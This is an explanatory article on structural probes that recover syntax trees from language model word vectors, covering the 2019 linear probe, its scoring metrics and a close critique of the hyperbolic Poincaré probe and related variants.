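# Variants of the structural probe: hyperbolic, kernel, orthogonal, labeled and polar

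## The linear structural probe and what it leaves out

A structural probe is a small trained map that recovers a sentence's syntax tree from the vectors a language model computes for its words. Hewitt and Manning (2019) introduced the method in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* and tested it on two English language models, ELMo and BERT. Their probe is linear, and it recovers only which words connect and how deep each word is in the tree. Later variants have added a curved geometry, a kernel, a rotation shared between tasks, arc directions and labels. The 2019 version is still in use. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, trained it on 13 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters from the Gemma-3, Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen families.

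### Word vectors, trees and probes

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. After each layer it has one list of numbers for every word in the sentence: 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT, 1,024 in the larger. That list is the word vector, written $h$. It depends on the whole sentence, so "dog" has one vector in "the dog barked" and another in "dog food". (Models often cut a word into pieces, in which case researchers average the vectors of the pieces.)

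ELMo and BERT learned from raw text, without syntax trees, but predicting text well seems to require some knowledge of syntax. Hewitt's companion post, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". The words "the store was out of food" appear consecutively, but the chef is the one who is out of food. A dependency tree records that "was" goes with "chef" rather than "store". Each word in the tree except the root is connected to one other word, its head, by an arc with a direction and a label. In this sentence, "chef" is one arc away from "was", and "store" is four arcs away.

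The root of the shorter sentence "The dog chased a cat" is "chased". A word's depth is the number of arcs between it and the root.

| Word | Head | Label | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | dog | det (determiner) | 2 |
| dog | chased | nsubj (subject) | 1 |
| chased | none | root | 0 |
| a | cat | det (determiner) | 2 |
| cat | chased | obj (object) | 1 |

The labels follow the guidelines in *Syntax*, from Universal Dependencies, a project that annotates many languages under one scheme. Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* that the root of "has chased" is the main verb in Universal Dependencies but "has" in a rival scheme. A probe's score therefore measures agreement with one annotation scheme, not with syntax as such.

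A probe is a small model that takes word vectors as input and learns to predict some linguistic property from them. Researchers first freeze the language model's parameters, so that training adjusts only the probe. Otherwise the model could change its vectors to suit the task, and a good score would reflect the new training. The probe has to stay weak for a similar reason. Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) observe in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* that a sufficiently expressive probe could learn any task given enough data. Its success would then not be evidence about the vectors.

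### The distance probe and the depth probe

The tree distance between two words is the number of arcs on the path that joins them. For the example sentence the distances are:

| | The | dog | chased | a | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| chased | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| a | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| cat | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The pairs at distance 1 are exactly the links of the tree, so anyone who has this matrix has the undirected tree. If the distances between five word vectors matched the matrix, the vectors would contain the tree as well. Raw word vectors carry a great deal besides syntax, however, and Hewitt and Manning look instead for a transformation of the vectors under which the distances match. Their distance probe is a single matrix $B$ with $k$ rows, and the distance it predicts between words $i$ and $j$ is

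$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 = \lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2 = \big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)^T\big(B(h_i-h_j)\big).$$

In words: multiply each vector by $B$, subtract one result from the other, square every coordinate of the difference and add up the squares. Training looks for the $B$ that brings these predictions as close as possible to the true distances $d_T$ in a corpus of hand-annotated sentences:

$$\min_B \sum_{\ell} \frac{1}{|s^\ell|^2} \sum_{i,j} \left| d_{T^\ell}(w_i^\ell,w_j^\ell) - d_B(h_i^\ell,h_j^\ell)^2 \right|.$$

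Here $\ell$ indexes the sentences and $|s^\ell|$ is the number of words in sentence $\ell$. Dividing by $|s^\ell|^2$, the number of word pairs, keeps long sentences from dominating. Hewitt and Manning fit the squared distance because it worked better in their experiments than the unsquared distance. Squared distances can also match a branching tree exactly, which unsquared distances cannot do.

The depth probe has the same form, but it measures the length of one transformed vector where the distance probe measures a difference between two. It has its own matrix, here called $C$ to keep the two apart, and its loss is

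$$\min_C \sum_{\ell} \frac{1}{|s^\ell|} \sum_{i} \left| \mathrm{depth}(w_i^\ell) - \lVert Ch_i^\ell\rVert^2 \right|.$$

A perfect depth probe would map "chased" to the origin, "dog" and "cat" to vectors of squared length 1, and the two determiners to vectors of squared length 2.

"Linear" describes only the step from $h$ to $Bh$. Each coordinate of $Bh$ is a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$, with the same weights for every word of every sentence, and doubling $h$ doubles $Bh$. The squared distance is not linear, since doubling both vectors quadruples it. *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) treats the rows of $B$ as a basis for a "syntactic subspace". The probe discards the part of $h$ at right angles to that subspace, and its rank is the number of independent dimensions it keeps. In the 2019 experiments, accuracy stopped rising once the rank reached 64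 or 128.

The probe therefore tests a quite strict hypothesis, that one fixed distance measure on the vector space reproduces the tree distance between every pair of words in every sentence. Reviewers of the 2019 paper asked why not simply predict each word's head, as parsers do. Hewitt and Manning granted that a deep network would almost certainly parse more accurately, but they wanted to test this global hypothesis. They also noted that distances depend less on debatable decisions about which word of a phrase is its head.

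### From predicted distances to a tree

The distances from a trained probe are not whole numbers. Suppose it gives the invented squared distances below for the example sentence, sorted from smallest to largest.

| Pair | Predicted | True |
|---|---|---|
| The–dog | 0.8 | 1 |
| a–cat | 0.9 | 1 |
| dog–chased | 1.3 | 1 |
| chased–cat | 1.4 | 1 |
| chased–a | 1.7 | 2 |
| dog–cat | 1.9 | 2 |
| The–chased | 2.2 | 2 |
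| dog–a | 2.8 | 3 |
| The–cat | 3.3 | 3 |
| The–a | 3.7 | 4 |

The predicted tree is the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the words with the smallest total predicted distance. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) finds it with Kruskal's algorithm, which goes down the sorted list and accepts each pair unless earlier links already connect its two words. Here it accepts the first four pairs, then stops because they join all five words. The result is the correct tree, with a total distance of 4.4. Other papers use Prim's algorithm, which grows a tree outwards by repeatedly adding the shortest link to a new word (*Derivational Probing*, 2025). Both algorithms return the same tree when no two distances are equal.

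If only the prediction for chased–a changes, falling from 1.7 to 1.2, it drops below the predictions for both dog–chased and chased–cat. Kruskal's algorithm then accepts The–dog, a–cat, chased–a and dog–chased, and never reaches chased–cat. The resulting tree is a left-to-right chain of neighbouring words.

The algorithm uses only the order of the predicted distances. Multiplying them all by ten, squaring them or taking their square roots preserves that order, so the spanning tree stays the same. Hall Maudslay and colleagues note that the order of the distances is enough to recover a tree. Hewitt and Manning can also train on squared distances and still speak of a distance, because taking the square root afterwards changes neither the tree nor any of their scores. This applies only once the predictions are made. The training loss depends on their sizes, so a probe trained on plain distances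 will generally end up with a different $B$.

### Four scores

UUAS, the undirected unlabeled attachment score, is the share of true links that the spanning tree contains. The predictions in the table score 4 out of 4, and the chain scores 3 out of 4. A program that simply links each word to the next, using no information about English, would also score 75% on this sentence. Hewitt and Manning measured 48.9% for this method on the Penn Treebank, a corpus of annotated *Wall Street Journal* text with longer sentences.

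The distance correlation, DSpr, uses all pairs of words, whether or not an arc links them. For each word, one ranks the other words by predicted distance and by true distance, then computes the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. Hewitt and Manning average the results over sentences of equal length, then over lengths from 5 to 50 words. The predictions in the table give an average of 0.96 when each word's correlation is computed over the other four words. No pair is out of order, but the average is below 1 because the true distances contain ties ("The" and "a" are both two arcs from "chased") and the predictions do not. After the change that produced the chain, the correlation for "chased" drops to 0 and the average to 0.78. Like the spanning tree, DSpr depends only on the order of the distances, not on their size.

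UAS, the unlabeled attachment score, is the share of words that receive the right head, so it requires a directed tree. If the chain is rooted at "chased", the words "The", "dog" and "chased" are correct, but "a" has "chased" as its head and "cat" has "a". One wrong link gives two words the wrong head, so UAS is 3 out of 5, while UUAS was 3 out of 4.

LAS, the labeled attachment score, also requires the right label. A probe that found the correct tree but swapped the subject and object labels would have a UAS of 5 out of 5 and a LAS of 3 out of 5. In *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) count arcs instead of words, which leaves out the root and would make the LAS in this example 2 out of 4.

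In 2019 the distance probe reached 82.5% UUAS and a DSpr of 0.86 on layer 15 of the larger BERT. On layer 16, the depth probe identified the root 90.1% of the time. The strongest baseline, which passed context-free word vectors through an untrained network layer, reached 59.8% UUAS and a DSpr of 0.73. BERT scored much higher, but the probe still recovered well over half of the links from the vectors of a network that had learned no syntax.

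### What the distances cannot tell

The distance probe cannot show the direction of a dependency, because the distance from "dog" to "chased" equals the distance from "chased" to "dog", whichever word is the head. Hewitt and Manning intended the depth probe to supply the direction, since the shallower of two linked words is the head. But they trained and scored the two probes separately and never combined their outputs into a directed tree.

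The probe also leaves out the labels on the links, and word depth cannot recover them. "A cat chased the dog" and "The dog chased a cat" have the same links, and each word has the same depth in both. Both nouns depend on the verb in each sentence, so even a perfect directed tree cannot show who chased whom without the labels nsubj and obj. Diego-Simón and colleagues opened their 2024 paper with this weakness, using an example about a cat and a mouse.

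Without labels, a single UUAS figure also hides how unevenly the probe recovers different grammatical relations. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, trained the 2019 probe on five models and computed the share of links recovered for each relation. The probe recovers the link between a passive verb and its auxiliary very reliably. Adverbial clauses ("the cookies burned because I forgot them") are about as common in the corpus, but the probe recovers them worst of all the relations the paper discusses. Most of the variation follows from how far apart the two words are in the sentence and how diverse the heads of the relation are.

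It is harder to tell syntax apart from other structure in the same vectors, such as word order. Diego-Simón and colleagues found in 2025 that the probe favours words that stand close together, whatever the grammar. In "The keys to the cabinet are big" it tends to link "are" to "cabinet" as well as to "keys". When adverbs pushed a subject and its verb three words apart, accuracy on that link fell by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and for links at depth 10 the probe did no better than the untransformed vectors. Overall it still comfortably beat those vectors and a word-order baseline. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest several possible explanations, including that the training data is full of adjacent links, that a linear map distorts a nonlinear encoding, or that language models do not represent the structure faithfully. The probe's score alone is not enough to tell which is right.

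Chen and Chin's result suggests that the probe also picks up grammar that the training trees lack. They compared "What did she think he ate?" and "What did she expect him to eat?" with a baseline, "What did she see him eat?". In all three trees, one arc joins the embedded subject to its verb. Yet in all 13 models, at a majority of layers, the probe places "he" and "ate" closer together than "him" and "eat" in the baseline, and places "him" and "eat" in the "expect" sentence further apart. Chen and Chin attribute this to phases, the units in which one branch of Chomskyan grammar builds clauses. The shifts are modest, roughly 5 to 20% of the baseline distance. Whether or not phases are the right explanation, the predicted distances evidently reflect other properties of the sentence as well as the annotated tree.

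Each successor takes on one or more of these gaps:

- DirProbe, from Kulmizev and colleagues, combines the distance and depth probes to recover direction.
- DepProbe, which Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank (2022), in *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees*, introduced, adds a second matrix that predicts labels, and takes direction from the predicted root.
- The Polar Probe of the 2024 paper reads labels and direction from angles, using a single matrix.
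- The orthogonal probe, from Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, separates the dimensions that serve syntax from those that serve word meaning or position.
- The Poincaré probe, from Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces*, tests whether flat geometry understates the syntax in the vectors, above all in deep trees.
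- The kernel probe, from White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, tests whether a linear probe misses syntax that the vectors encode nonlinearly.

### Where a variant can depart from the original

The 2019 distance probe has four parts that a variant can change independently: the map from $h$ to $Bh$, the distance measured between the mapped vectors, the training loss, and the step that turns distances into a tree. Only changes to the map or the distance bear on the claim that syntax is linearly readable.

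| Probe | Map | Distance | Training loss | Tree-building step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poincaré | two linear maps with a projection into curved space between them | hyperbolic | same form | spanning tree |
| Kernel | one matrix | computed through a kernel | same form, with optional penalties on the matrix | spanning tree |
| Orthogonal | a rotation, then a scaling vector for each task | flat | adds a penalty that keeps the rotation orthogonal | none, as its scores are rank correlations |
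| DirProbe | separate matrices for distance and depth | flat | the two 2019 losses | an algorithm for directed trees |
| DepProbe | separate matrices for distance and labels | flat | adds a loss for labels | grows the tree from a predicted root |
| Polar | one matrix | flat, with angles for labels | adds a loss for angles | spanning tree, then angles |

If the new distance is a strictly increasing function of the old one, then for a given $B$ the spanning tree and DSpr do not change. Any gain must come from training, which may produce a different $B$ under the new distance.

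The loss can matter more than the geometry. Hall Maudslay and colleagues kept Hewitt and Manning's matrix and distance and changed only the training loss. Their loss is the total predicted distance along the true tree minus the total along the current spanning tree. For the predictions in the table above, the tree is already correct, so the loss is 4.4 minus 4.4, or zero, and training has nothing left to correct. The 2019 loss on the same predictions is 0.192 because none of the distances is exact, so training would keep adjusting them. On multilingual BERT, the new loss raised UUAS in seven of nine languages, by 11.1 points in English, but lowered DSpr in all nine.

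The example sentence shows how both can happen at once. A probe that gave the four true links a distance of 1 and every other pair a distance of 5 would score 100% UUAS, but its DSpr would be only 0.89, because it would not distinguish words two arcs apart from words four arcs apart. When Hall Maudslay and colleagues recomputed all distances from the predicted trees, the average difference in DSpr between the two methods shrank to 0.0006. They tentatively prefer UUAS, as the better understood measure. That seems right for finding out which words connect, but the 2019 hypothesis concerned all pairs of words, and UUAS does not test it. A variant's higher UUAS than the original's is evidence about its geometry only if both probes were trained on the same loss.

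## Measuring distances in hyperbolic space

The Poincaré probe replaces the flat space of the 2019 probe with hyperbolic space, a curved space with more room for trees. On layer 7 of the smaller BERT, Chen and colleagues' distance probe recovered 83.7% of the links, against 79.8% for the 2019 probe. The gain remains against a retrained flat probe, but flat probes with a simple nonlinear step do just as well. Curvature has no effect in the depth probe.

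### Why trees fit hyperbolic space

In a tree, the only path between two words on separate branches from the root goes up to the root and down again, so if each word is four arcs below the root, they are eight arcs apart. In flat space, the straight line between two points can be shorter than the route through a third, and this makes it impossible to draw some trees with their distances preserved. In "The dog chased a cat yesterday", the words "dog", "cat" and "yesterday" all depend on "chased", so each is one arc from the verb and two arcs from the other two. For "dog" and "cat" to be 2 apart while both are 1 from "chased", they must lie on exactly opposite sides of it. "Yesterday" would then have to lie opposite both of them, which is impossible in any number of dimensions.

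Hyperbolic space has more room away from the centre than Euclidean space. A circle of radius $r$ in the hyperbolic plane has a circumference of $2\pi \sinh r$ instead of $2\pi r$, and $\sinh r$ grows roughly like $e^r/2$. At radius 6, the circumference is about 1,267 instead of 38. The number of nodes in a full tree also grows exponentially with depth, so each new level can fit on a larger circle.

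Shortcuts also save less. Take two points at distance $r$ from the origin, with an angle $\theta$ between their directions. Their hyperbolic distance $d$ satisfies

$$\cosh d = \cosh^2 r - \sinh^2 r \cos\theta.$$

At a right angle the last term vanishes. For $r = 2$ this gives $\cosh d = 3.76^2 = 14.15$, so $d = 3.34$.

| Distance of both points from the origin | Direct, flat | Direct, hyperbolic | Through the origin |
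|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.83 | 3.34 | 4 |
| 6 | 8.5 | 11.3 | 12 |

For two points equally far from the origin and at a right angle to each other, the direct route in flat space is always 29% shorter than the route through the origin. In hyperbolic space it is at most 0.69 units shorter, however far out the points are. At radius 6, hyperbolic distances are already close to those in a tree rooted at the origin.

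*Representation Tradeoffs for Hyperbolic Embeddings* (De Sa, Gu and colleagues, 2018) gives a construction that places any tree in two-dimensional hyperbolic space with arbitrarily little distortion. *Hyperbolic Entailment Cones for Learning Hierarchical Embeddings* (2018) points out that flat space cannot match this even with an unlimited number of dimensions. However, small regions of hyperbolic space look flat, so the points have to be far apart before the curvature helps, as *Tree! I am no Tree! I am a Low Dimensional Hyperbolic Embedding* (2020) notes. In the table, for example, the hyperbolic distance at radius 2 is still closer to the flat distance than to the tree distance.

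The benefit also shrinks as dimensions are added. The survey *Hyperbolic Large Language Models* (2025) repeats Nickel and Kiela's well-known claim that two hyperbolic dimensions captured the nouns of WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific, better than 200 flat ones. *Comparing Euclidean and Hyperbolic Embeddings on the WordNet Nouns Hypernymy Graph* (Bansal and Benton, 2021) repeated the experiment and found that flat space did at least as well once it had 50 dimensions. Hyperbolic space kept its advantage only with very few dimensions, whereas the Poincaré probe has 64.

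### How the probe works

The probe takes its name from the Poincaré ball, which represents hyperbolic space with ordinary coordinates. The ball contains all points whose ordinary length is less than 1. A point's hyperbolic distance from the origin grows without limit as the point approaches the edge. The distance is 2 for a point of ordinary length 0.76 and 6 for a point of length 0.995.

For each word, the probe goes through three steps, and a fourth compares two words.

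1. A matrix $P$ with 64 rows turns the word vector $h$ into the 64 numbers $Ph$. This step is linear, as in the 2019 probe.

2. The exponential map at the origin moves the result into the ball. It keeps the direction of $Ph$ and shrinks its length to less than 1:

$$p = \exp_0(Ph) = \tanh(\lVert Ph\rVert)\,\frac{Ph}{\lVert Ph\rVert}.$$

3. A second matrix $Q$, with 64 rows and 64 columns, moves the point within the ball. Ordinary multiplication could push the point past the edge, so the probe uses the hyperbolic version, called Möbius multiplication:

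$$q = Q \otimes p = \tanh\!\left(\frac{\lVert Qp\rVert}{\lVert p\rVert}\tanh^{-1}\lVert p\rVert\right)\frac{Qp}{\lVert Qp\rVert}.$$

4. The distance between two words is

$$d(q_i,q_j) = 2\tanh^{-1}\lVert -q_i \oplus q_j\rVert,$$

where $\oplus$ is Möbius addition, the hyperbolic counterpart of adding vectors:

$$x \oplus y = \frac{(1+2\langle x,y\rangle+\lVert y\rVert^2)\,x + (1-\lVert x\rVert^2)\,y}{1+2\langle x,y\rangle+\lVert x\rVert^2\lVert y\rVert^2}.$$

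The training losses are those of 2019 with the new distance in place of the old. For a sentence of $t$ words they are

$$\frac{1}{t^2}\sum_{i,j}\left|d_T(w_i,w_j) - d(q_i,q_j)^2\right| \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{t}\sum_i\left|\mathrm{depth}(w_i) - d(q_i,0)^2\right|.$$

Both fit the square of the hyperbolic distance. A minimum spanning tree then turns the predicted distances into links, as before.

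A hyperbolic probe is no harder to train than a flat one. The word positions lie in hyperbolic space, but $P$ and $Q$ are ordinary matrices, so Chen and colleagues could use Adam, the standard optimizer used in 2019. They trained for up to 40 passes through the data and chose the version with the lowest loss on held-out sentences. For the smaller BERT, the two matrices contain 53,248 trained numbers, compared with 589,824 in a full-rank 2019 probe.

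### Scores on ELMo and BERT

Chen and colleagues used the same treebank, models and scores as Hewitt and Manning. Each cell below lists the flat probe's figure first and the Poincaré probe's second. NSpr, the depth counterpart of DSpr, is the rank correlation between predicted and true depths.

| Vectors | UUAS (%) | DSpr | Root found (%) | NSpr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo0 (no context) | 26.8 / 25.8 | 0.44 / 0.44 | 54.3 / 53.5 | 0.56 / 0.49 |
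| LINEAR (word position only) | 48.9 / 45.7 | 0.58 / 0.58 | 2.9 / 4.5 | 0.27 / 0.26 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 / 79.8 | 0.83 / 0.87 | 86.5 / 88.4 | 0.87 / 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 / 83.7 | 0.85 / 0.88 | 88.0 / 91.3 | 0.87 / 0.88 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 / 85.1 | 0.86 / 0.89 | 89.4 / 91.1 | 0.88 / 0.88 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 / 85.9 | 0.87 / 0.90 | 90.1 / 91.7 | 0.89 / 0.89 |

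The first two rows are baselines without syntax. The Poincaré probe's UUAS falls on both, whereas a probe that had simply become a better parser would be expected to improve on them too. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that their probe is more sensitive to syntax already in the vectors.

All 24 flat figures are identical to those Hewitt and Manning printed in 2019, so Chen and colleagues evidently copied them instead of training new flat probes. They come from full-rank probes, while the Poincaré probe has rank 64. The LINEAR row is not a like-for-like comparison either, because the 48.9% is the score of the fixed word-to-word chain, with no probe, while the 45.7% seems to come from a probe trained on vectors that encode position.

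Chen and colleagues also trained a flat distance probe themselves, with two matrices and nothing between them, and report the result in an appendix. On layer 7 of BERT-base it reached a UUAS of 79.9%, almost the same as the copied figure, so the gain of about 4 points in UUAS does not come from a change in the set-up. The appendix has no such check for a depth probe trained on its own. The notes to the code also recommend training several times and checking the mean and variance, but the published table gives only one figure per cell.

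Further experiments on layer 7 of BERT-base show where the distance probe gains most:

- **Rank.** Neither probe improves much beyond about 64 dimensions, and the gap between them is widest at low ranks.
- **Sentence length.** The Poincaré probe's advantage is clearer in longer sentences.
- **Arc length.** It recovers more of the relations whose two words tend to stand far apart. The arc lengths in its predicted trees are also closer to the true ones.
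- **Curvature.** The best value is about −1, the one used in the main experiments. As the curvature approaches 0, the scores approach those of the flat probe.

The results on length are useful in themselves, since the 2019 probe is biased towards neighbouring words. Chen and colleagues read them as a sign that the Euclidean probe misses deeper syntax. But breakdowns by length test depth only indirectly, because a long sentence doesn't always have a deep parse tree and a long arc can be near the root.

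The curvature result is the best evidence in the paper that the distance itself matters, because everything else about the probe stays the same. A related experiment, in which one two-dimensional probe learned distance and depth together, is harder to interpret. UUAS rose from 24.3% in flat space to 40.5% at curvature −1, as the theory predicts, but it was already 38.7% at curvature −0.1. At that curvature, two points at distance 2 from the origin, in directions at right angles, are 2.92 apart, compared with 2.83 in flat space. Such a small change in the distances seems unlikely to account for a gain of 14 points, so some other difference in how the probes trained may well have contributed.

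Chen and colleagues also applied the Poincaré probe to sentiment. They placed one point for "positive" and one for "negative" in the ball, and classified film reviews by the total distance of their words from each. With trainable points, the Poincaré probe reached 84.9% accuracy on layer 9 of BERT-base and the flat probe 81.7%. Fixing the two points in advance lowered the flat probe's accuracy by 3.3 percentage points and the Poincaré probe's by 0.7. Although the training labels described whole sentences, the locations of individual words in the probe space also separated positive, negative and neutral words. On vectors that encode only a word's position in the sentence, both probes were right just 48.4% of the time, close to guessing.

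### The depth probe is a flat probe

The formulas above simplify considerably. Write $v = Ph$. Step 2 gives a point $p$ in the direction of $v$ with length $\tanh\lVert v\rVert$, so $\tanh^{-1}\lVert p\rVert$ is just $\lVert v\rVert$. The ratio $\lVert Qp\rVert/\lVert p\rVert$ equals $\lVert Qv\rVert/\lVert v\rVert$, because $p$ and $v$ differ only in length. With these two substitutions, step 3 becomes

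$$q = \tanh(\lVert Qv\rVert)\,\frac{Qv}{\lVert Qv\rVert} = \exp_0(QPh).$$

Multiplying $h$ by the single matrix $A = QP$ and then moving the result into the ball gives the same point. Chen and colleagues say in a footnote that $Q$ is redundant in theory and that they kept it mainly because it made training more stable.

They do not mention what this implies for depth. The distance of a word from the origin is

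$$d(q,0) = 2\tanh^{-1}\!\big(\tanh\lVert Ah\rVert\big) = 2\lVert Ah\rVert,$$

and its square is

$$d(q,0)^2 = 4\lVert QPh\rVert^2 = \lVert 2Ah\rVert^2.$$

This is exactly the prediction of the 2019 depth probe with $C = 2A$, and the loss is the same. The result holds for any curvature, because the curvature cancels out of the distance from the origin. A Poincaré depth probe is therefore a flat depth probe of rank at most 64.

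Curvature cannot explain why the share of roots found rose from 88.0% to 91.3%. A richer set of possible predictions cannot explain it either, since a full-rank flat probe can represent everything a rank-64 one can. The lower rank may have reduced overfitting, training a product of two matrices may have led to a better solution, the researchers' own code for extracting BERT's vectors may have produced slightly different input, or the rise may be due to chance. A flat depth probe trained in the same way should do just as well.

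The depth columns of the table thus show that the set-up alone can change root accuracy on BERT by up to 3.3 percentage points and NSpr on ELMo0 by 0.07. The gains in the distance columns are of similar size, so there would be little reason to trust them without the retrained flat probe in the appendix.

The equivalence applies to depth probes trained on their own. When one pair of matrices fits both distance and depth, curvature can affect the depth scores, because the distance loss also shapes the matrices. Chen and colleagues trained such joint probes to draw their trees. On layer 7 of BERT-base, the flat version found 83.3% of roots and 73.8% of links, while the Poincaré version found 88.6% and 78.2%. Both did worse than separate probes for distance and depth.

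### What the squared distance changes

The distance probe uses curvature, but the usual argument for hyperbolic space does not directly apply to it. That argument concerns plain distances, where two words eight arcs apart in the tree should be eight units apart in the space, up to a common scale. The probe's loss instead fits the *square* of the hyperbolic distance to the tree distance, so the hyperbolic distance should match the square root of the tree distance. The same two words should then be $\sqrt 8 \approx 2.83$ units apart.

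Flat space can hold these exactly. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, proved that any tree with $n$ nodes fits into $n-1$ flat dimensions if one measures squared distance. The proof is a recipe: put the root at the origin, and give every arc its own direction, at right angles to all the others. For "The dog chased a cat", with perpendicular directions $e_1$ to $e_4$, the positions are:

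| Word | Position |
|---|---|
| chased | $0$ |
| dog | $e_1$ |
| cat | $e_2$ |
| The | $e_1 + e_3$ |
| a | $e_2 + e_4$ |

Going from "The" to "a" takes four perpendicular steps of length 1. By Pythagoras, the squared distance is 4, the number of arcs between the two words. The same method places "yesterday", which could not be placed using plain distances, by adding a fifth direction, $e_5$. Researchers who study evolutionary trees use the same idea and call it square root embedding, as in *Phylogenetic trees and Euclidean embeddings* (2016). Coenen and colleagues suggested that it could be a useful alternative to methods that need hyperbolic geometry.

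A word at depth 4 should be at distance 2 from the root, and two such words on separate branches should be 2.83 apart, which is exactly the flat distance at a right angle. The hyperbolic distance at a right angle is 3.34, whose square is 11.2 instead of 8, so a hyperbolic probe would have to narrow the angle to about 64 degrees. Hyperbolic space does resemble a tree at the larger radius in the table, but that radius would correspond to a word 36 arcs below the root, and hardly any sentence is that deep.

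Curvature might still help. The exact flat solution needs one dimension per arc, so a probe of rank 64 has enough dimensions only for sentences of up to 65 words. The probe also uses the same matrix for every sentence, so it cannot choose new directions for each one, and it is limited to the directions that BERT's vectors provide. If several arcs have to share a direction, the extra room in hyperbolic space could help, which would fit the larger gains at low rank and in long sentences. But this argument is different from the theorem about low distortion, and none of the experiments tests it directly. Plain hyperbolic distance, with a free scale so that the arcs could be long, would test the original idea better.

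### Curvature or just nonlinearity

The hyperbolic distance also makes the probe nonlinear. In the appendix, Chen and colleagues tested whether nonlinearity alone would be enough. They kept the distance Euclidean and put a nonlinear function (ReLU, sigmoid or tanh) between two matrices. The table gives UUAS in per cent. Its last row, added here, is the BERT score minus the ELMo0 score.

| Vectors | Flat, linear | Flat, ReLU | Flat, sigmoid | Flat, tanh | Poincaré |
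|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.9 | 84.0 | 84.5 | 84.0 | 83.7 |
| ELMo0 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 29.8 | 29.6 | 25.8 |
| Word position only | 48.3 | 48.5 | 47.8 | 48.2 | 45.7 |
| Random vectors | 18.7 | 21.5 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 19.9 |
| BERT minus ELMo0 | 53.2 | 54.5 | 54.7 | 54.4 | 57.9 |

On BERT, all three flat nonlinear probes score slightly higher than the Poincaré probe, and all four have a DSpr of 0.88. The Poincaré probe's improvement over the linear probe therefore does not show that the syntax in BERT's vectors is hyperbolic. Chen and colleagues say in the main text that one cannot conclude that the syntactic subspace is hyperbolic, and they call their work exploratory.

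The baselines give the Poincaré probe some support. The other nonlinear probes also gain about 3 points on ELMo0, which contains no information about context, while the Poincaré probe loses about 1. Its margin over that baseline is roughly 3 points wider than theirs. On random vectors the difference is smaller, between 1 and 2 points. If a probe should respond to syntax and little else, the Poincaré probe is the best of the five, but it is hard to say how firm that ranking is because each cell in the table has only one figure.

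One possible reason for the shared gain is that all the nonlinear probes can use information that the 2019 distance probe discards. The flat linear distance depends only on the difference $h_i - h_j$. If one adds the same vector to every word in a sentence, nothing changes. The hyperbolic distance depends on where the two words are as well. With $u = 2Ah$, it satisfies

$$\cosh d = \cosh\lVert u_i\rVert\cosh\lVert u_j\rVert - \sinh\lVert u_i\rVert\sinh\lVert u_j\rVert\cos\theta,$$

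where $\theta$ is the angle between $u_i$ and $u_j$. Distances along a line through the origin are the same as in flat space. All others are longer, and the further out the words are, the longer they get. A word's length $\lVert u\rVert$ can therefore affect which links the spanning tree contains, even if the flat distances are equal. A ReLU, sigmoid or tanh before the subtraction also makes the absolute position matter. Whether this explains the gain is an open question, but it would account for the similar scores of such different functions.

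The Poincaré distance probe thus gives up part of the 2019 claim, that a single linear map is enough. A good Poincaré score shows that the tree can be recovered with a linear map followed by a fixed nonlinear formula, but it is not evidence that the tree is linearly readable. The probe remains very small because the formula has no trained parameters. To attribute a gain to curvature, researchers should also train a flat linear probe and a flat nonlinear probe, both at the same rank.

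### Newer models

Researchers using hyperbolic probes on recent models have mostly studied reasoning. *Hyperbolic Geometry of Reasoning*, a 2026 workshop paper, compares flat and hyperbolic probes on two 7-billion-parameter models: a version of DeepSeek-R1 trained to reason step by step, and the standard Qwen2.5. The author's post *What Hyperbolic Geometry Reveals About How LLMs Reason* gives the details. The probes have five dimensions and predict how many steps apart two points in a logical argument are. At the last layer, the hyperbolic probe reached a rank correlation of 0.967 on both models. The flat probe reached 0.955 on Qwen2.5 but only 0.488 on DeepSeek-R1, although it had scored about 0.97 at earlier layers.

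That difference is large, and the square-root problem does not arise because the probe fits plain distances. But the arguments in the dataset are chains without branches, which fit on a straight line in flat space, so the advantage of hyperbolic space for trees cannot explain the difference. The paper makes the same observation and concludes that the model's own geometry must favour hyperbolic decoding. A simpler possibility is that a nonlinear map copes better with variation in vector length, which increased greatly in DeepSeek-R1 between the last two layers tested. A flat probe with a tanh layer would help to distinguish the two explanations.

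*HyperGuide* (2026) does involve branching. It uses a trained encoder to place the intermediate states of Qwen2.5-7B's solutions to mathematics problems in hyperbolic space, and compares this with a flat encoder. Tests on sets of three states checked whether the distances follow the tree of possible solutions. The hyperbolic encoder was right 88.7% of the time and the flat one 78.2%. When the states came from different branches, the figures were 82.1% and 69.8%. This is better evidence that curvature helps with branching trees, but each result comes from a single training run. The encoders are also meant to guide the model's reasoning, so the scores reflect what an encoder can learn more than how the original vectors are arranged.

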